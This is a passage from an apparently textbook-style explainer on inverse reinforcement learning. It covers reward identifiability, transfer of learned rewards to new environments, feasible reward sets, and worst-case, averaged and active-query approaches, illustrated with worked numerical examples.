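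In a third kind of mismatch, the learner can't carry out the expert's behaviour. A robot arm with a shorter reach than the person's may be unable to follow the demonstrated path even if it has exactly the right reward, and adding features to the reward wouldn't change that. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case by measuring how closely the policies available to the learner can approach the best possible improvement.

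Restricting the set of possible rewards can reduce ambiguity, and it can also protect against a wrong discount factor or model of where actions lead. But Skalse notes that this protection works only if the person's own reward is in the restricted set. A robot that considers only closeness to the laptop could never learn the strange reward with 1,000 at L, or learn that Cal wants the cup upright.

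## Can a system act well without knowing which reward is right?

A robot may not need to know which of several rewards is right. If the same path is best under all of them, it can take that path. For example, it needn't know whether someone prefers mornings to evenings, because nobody can choose between them. A learner that knows the reward up to a constant can plan well in every environment, but planning well in one particular environment can require knowing less about the reward.

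### When every candidate leads to the same behaviour

Rolland and colleagues worked out exactly when a learner can act well without knowing which reward is right. Suppose the learner has watched two people with the same reward, each in a different environment, and it picks any reward that fits what both did. The chosen reward is certain to give the best policy in a third environment only if watching one of those people there would teach the learner nothing more about their reward.

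The test uses the same kind of matrix as the rank condition for full identification. Adding the third environment introduces |S| unknown values, one for each state. If the rank also rises by exactly |S|, the new equations only determine those values and rule out none of the remaining rewards. If it rises by more, at least one reward that fits both people gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer who knows these can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

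The condition is easier to see in terms of shaping. Any two rewards that fit both people differ by an amount that is pure shaping in both of the old environments. The learner can ignore the difference if it is also pure shaping in the new environment. It can't ignore the difference between the flat and the uneven reward once the door jams, because that difference is shaping only while the door works.

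The firm whose productivity varies randomly passes this test. Rolland and colleagues found that observing the firm at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 left much of its reward undetermined but was enough to predict its investment at a volatility of 0.6. Adding this third environment must therefore have raised the rank by exactly 400, the number of states.

The same pattern appeared on a grid where wind, which nobody can influence, pushes the agent around. After the learner had watched four people, each under a different wind distribution, watching more people did not help. The recovered reward was visibly wrong, but it gave the right policy under wind the learner had never seen.

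### Environments that are different enough

These results assume that the learner knows each person's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the learner can do very badly when it doesn't. In its example, a person likes one of two places, L and R. In the first environment, they end up at R with probability 3/4, whatever they do. In the second, the probability is 1/4, except that one action at R raises the chance of staying there by a small amount β. The discount factor is 0.9.

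The pair passes the rank test for any β above zero. But if β is 0.01, someone at R who likes L avoids that action about 50.2 per cent of the time, and someone who dislikes L avoids it about 49.8 per cent of the time. Telling these two people apart would take roughly 50,000 choices. A learner with less data could easily return the true reward with its sign reversed. In a new environment where actions matter more, a robot that plans with the reversed reward loses about 4.8 units of return, compared with the 10 units earned by staying at L forever.

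The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. The shaping terms of each environment form a space, and every such space contains the constants. The angle θ measures how close two of these spaces come to sharing any other direction. If the learned reward explains both people's behaviour to within some error, the loss in any new environment is at most

C × (error in explaining the behaviour) / sin²(θ/2)

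where C depends on the size of the problem and on how noisy the people are. In the earlier world of L and R, with γ = 0.5, a door that always works and one that works nine times in ten give an angle of 1.2 degrees. A door that always works and one that is jammed in both directions give 26.6 degrees. If C is the same for both pairs, the guarantee from the first pair is about 470 times weaker.

Two environments are different enough if any reward change that goes undetected in one, because it only moves value between present and future, would clearly change behaviour in the other. The angle depends on the reward change that is hardest to detect, so a dramatic change to one small part of an environment isn't enough. For example, jamming one door in one direction in a building with 100 rooms only reduces the number of undetectable dimensions from 100 to 99.

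Similar environments also help, because a reward learned from one person in one environment transfers approximately to environments close to it. The formal guarantees are loose, because under the usual entropy model C can grow exponentially with how far ahead people look. The guarantees also require a minimum rate of visits to every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later avoided this requirement for given features in a single environment. In a windy grid test, a learner watched one person in a north wind and another in an east wind. Its reward transferred better to a south wind when the north and east winds were stronger.

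### Keeping every reward that fits

If the candidate rewards don't all lead to the same behaviour, a learner can still return the whole feasible set instead of picking one reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) treat each piece of evidence as a constraint, and the feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all the constraints. A claim that a demonstration is optimal keeps only the rewards under which no policy does better. A claim that it is within t of optimal keeps more of them. A preference for the second of two trajectories keeps the rewards that score the second at least as high as the first. To estimate the feasible set from data, the learner counts how often each person visits each state and takes each action, estimates where actions lead, and puts these estimates into the constraints.

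Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, apply this to people who all make mistakes. Someone declares a limit εₖ on how far each demonstrator k falls short, and the learner keeps the rewards r for which

(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ εₖ for every k

For example, suppose we know that a person dislikes closeness to the laptop and tilt, with penalties p₁ and p₂ that add up to 1. The best available path scores (0.2, 0.2) on these features. One demonstrator takes a path scoring (0.2, 0.8), which loses 0.6p₂ relative to the best path, and another takes one scoring (0.8, 0.2), which loses 0.6p₁. If we assume the first loses at most 0.3 and the second at most 0.4, then p₂ is at most 0.5 and p₁ is at most 0.67. Since the penalties add up to 1, even these imperfect demonstrations narrow p₁ considerably,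 to between 0.5 and 0.67. But if we set both limits to 0.2, no reward fits, because each penalty is at most 0.33 and they can't add up to 1.

Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can approach the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that their different mistakes rule out enough wrong rewards. They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. From the set, they chose the reward that put the demonstrators furthest ahead of a deliberately poor policy. They then measured how far the best behaviour under the true reward fell short of optimal under the learned reward.

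| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL treats the detours that most demonstrators take as something they want, so adding demonstrators hardly improves its results. A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. With one demonstrator, the learned score was higher for a fully correct answer than for a nearly correct one 63.7 per cent of the time. With five demonstrators, this rose to 75.2 per cent. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

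This result is encouraging, but the feasible-set method still preferred the worse answer a quarter of the time after seeing every tool used correctly. The method also depends on the declared limits being loose enough to include the true reward. If a limit is too strict, the learner cannot directly detect the error unless the set becomes empty. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance, which requires an independent way to measure it.

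### Three rewards and two paths

The person with the cup showed only that the weights on closeness and tilt add up to −4. Suppose three candidate rewards remain, and the robot has to choose between path A, which scores 0.2 on closeness and 0.8 on tilt, and path B, which scores 0.7 on closeness and 0.2 on tilt.

| Candidate reward | Path A | Path B | Loss if A is chosen | Loss if B is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
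| −4x₁ | −0.8 | −2.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| −3x₁ − x₂ | −1.4 | −2.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| −4x₂ | −3.2 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Average | −1.8 | −1.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Worst case | −3.2 | −2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A learner that picks one candidate reward might choose −4x₁ and take path A, with a predicted loss of zero. If the person cares only about tilt, the actual loss is 2.4. A learner that weights the candidates equally also takes path A, with an average loss of 0.80. A learner that minimises the worst-case loss takes path B, which loses at most 2.0. If the robot can choose at random, taking path A 45 per cent of the time and path B otherwise reduces the largest expected loss to about 1.09, although each trip still follows only one path.

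The cautious learner has to compare losses rather than rewards. Adding 1 to both entries in the −4x₂ row doesn't change that person's preferences or the losses, but it raises the lowest reward on path A to −2.2, which would make A look safer than B. Losses still depend on scale, so a candidate with weights ten times as large would dominate the worst case.

### Guarding against the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli first specify what the learned reward will be used for. Each use has a set of possible outputs and a loss for each output under each reward. The learner picks the output whose largest loss over the feasible set of rewards is smallest. For planning in a new kitchen, the output is a policy, and the loss is how far it falls short of the best policy there. For estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another, the output is a number, and the loss is its error.

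A learner can estimate a number without knowing which reward is right. It finds the largest and smallest values that any feasible reward allows and returns the midpoint. In the paper's example, a driver called Alice likes some objects on a road more than others, and the learner has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. One demonstration and five comparisons left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.2 and the true value was 0.39. The midpoint could not have been wrong by more than 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

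The range matters more here than the midpoint because it includes zero, which means the six pieces of evidence did not establish which way of steering Alice prefers. An algorithm that returned a single reward would have hidden this. Lazzati and Metelli recommend always calculating the worst-case loss. If it is too large for the purpose, someone has to collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

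If the system outputs a reward, the safest choice may be one that doesn't fit the data. Suppose 0 and 10 are the only rewards for an action that fit the data. Then 5 is certainly wrong, but it has the smallest worst-case error.

Matching the demonstrator's feature counts guards against the worst case in the original environment because it works for any reward weights. The worst case is harder to handle in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* points out that finding the safest policy is computationally hard in general. It also notes that every policy has infinite worst-case loss unless the size of the rewards is limited, and it is unclear how the choice of limit affects the result.

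### Averaging over the set

That paper instead uses averages, which are much easier to compute. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over the candidates equals its return under the average reward. For the three candidates above, the average reward is −2.33x₁ − 1.67x₂, which gives −1.8 for path A and −1.97 for path B, as in the table. The paper calls the average reward the centroid, and a robot that plans with it minimises its average loss over the whole set.

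The difficulty is choosing the weights for the average. If we give the tilt candidate a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.3, the best choice switches from A to B, and the demonstrations don't favour equal weights over these.

The paper proves that a prior that draws every entry of the reward uniformly between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal. The paper instead uses a prior that limits the values of states and the advantages of actions, which makes every policy equally likely to be optimal in the environment where people gave the demonstrations. This balance may not hold in the new environment, where the robot has to act.

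With this prior, the average reward for a noisy demonstrator is λ log π(a|s), which amounts to a copy of the demonstrator's behaviour. The shaping terms cancel because the prior gives each value function v and its opposite −v equal weight. For a perfect demonstrator, the average reward is 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

A robot that plans with these rewards tries to repeat what the demonstrator did. The paper tested this on a grid of 100 squares by swapping the left and right controls, and the up and down controls, in the new environment. The resulting policies mostly replayed the demonstrator's actions. That suits a person who cares about the movements themselves, but someone who pressed "right" to reach the kitchen would see the robot press "right" and move away from it. Fu and colleagues had raised the same objection. The centroid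 paper acknowledges their result and defends the reward as the one that minimises average error when we know nothing else. That defence is fair, but we usually do know something else, such as that people press buttons to get somewhere.

### When the set is too large

When a reward network learns its own features, a cautious rule may not help the robot choose what to do. Suppose rewards lie between −10 and 10, and the network is flexible enough to fit the demonstrations while giving any value in that range to two new paths. One reward function that fits the demonstrations gives the first path 10 and the second −10, and another does the opposite. Each path then has a worst-case loss of 20 compared with the other, so the cautious rule ranks them equally, even if one is a sensible detour and the other drops the cup.

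If a demonstrated path is still available, its reward may be known well enough to make its worst-case loss smaller than that of other paths. The rule will then select that path, and the robot will only repeat what it was shown. Skalse and colleagues' worst-case result about changed environments is consistent with this.

Averaging the candidate rewards always gives an answer, but it is vulnerable to strong optimisation. Suppose three candidates score one plan at 10, 0 and 0, and another at 3, 3 and 3, all measured as gains over the demonstrated behaviour. The first plan has the higher average, 3.3 against 3, even though two candidates score it no better than the demonstrated behaviour. A planner that searches millions of plans will probably find one like this, though it might not if it searched only a few, because the plans with the highest averages are those that some candidate greatly overrates.

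Suppose many plans are equally good, and a candidate reward's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 plans will score about 1.5 too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 3.2 too high. Averaging the scores from five candidates with independent errors reduces the 3.2 to about 1.4. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the candidates share, as in the reward-model ensembles whose members all favoured lists.

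A cautious planner avoids the plan that scores 10, 0 and 0 under three candidate rewards, but only if it has the candidates that score the plan 0. Nobody can list every reward network that fits the data. A few training runs produce only a few candidates, and even if these agree, others that fit the data may disagree. The obvious defences are to train candidates that differ as much as possible, to limit how far the planner may depart from familiar behaviour, and to restrict the features. Each gives up some of the flexibility that was the reason for using a network.

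### Asking where the candidates disagree

A robot that knows where its candidates disagree can also ask the person about those cases. In the example with paths A and B, the three candidates predict that the person will choose A with probabilities 0.88, 0.71 and 0.08. If the robot starts by weighting the candidates equally, asks the person to choose and updates on the answer, its average loss falls from 0.80 to about 0.23. Asking about the original pair of paths would leave the loss at 0.80, because all three candidates predict the same answer.

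One answer from a person helps a robot less if the robot guards against the worst case. People make mistakes, so the answer rules out none of the three candidate rewards, and the largest possible loss stays the same. The robot has to ask repeatedly, or drop candidates that have become very unlikely and accept a small chance of dropping the right one.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to whole environments. After each demonstration, the learner calculates how much information each available environment could still provide about the uncertain directions of the reward, and asks for the next demonstration in the environment that could provide the most. The paper proves that a robot's loss in an environment is at most this remaining information multiplied by the current uncertainty about the reward. The learner therefore asks for help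 where the learned reward might fail worst.

In a test with 100 random mazes, this method performed as well after 20 demonstrations as going through the mazes in order did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the person could not reach any goal. In those mazes the person wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all equally rewarding.

On another set of problems, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations and measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When the training environments were an uneven mixture of similar and unusual ones, the loss was 0.126 with chosen environments, 0.196 when the learner took them in turn, and 0.200 for a learner that copied behaviour from one environment. When the training environments all differed from each other about equally, choosing them made little difference (0.029 against 0.032).

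Asking for more feedback also has limits. The paper proves that if no available environment reveals some direction of the reward, more demonstrations don't reduce the resulting loss in new environments. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, new comparisons didn't fix the policies, although questions chosen by disagreement might have helped more.

The method also assumes that the features are known. The researchers suggest extending it to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features and measuring uncertainty only in the weights applied to them. That would make the calculation manageable, but every candidate reward would share the same features. If the hidden layer had merged closeness and tilt into one feature, the candidates' scores for a tilted cup far from the laptop would differ only in scale, and the robot would have little reason to ask about it.
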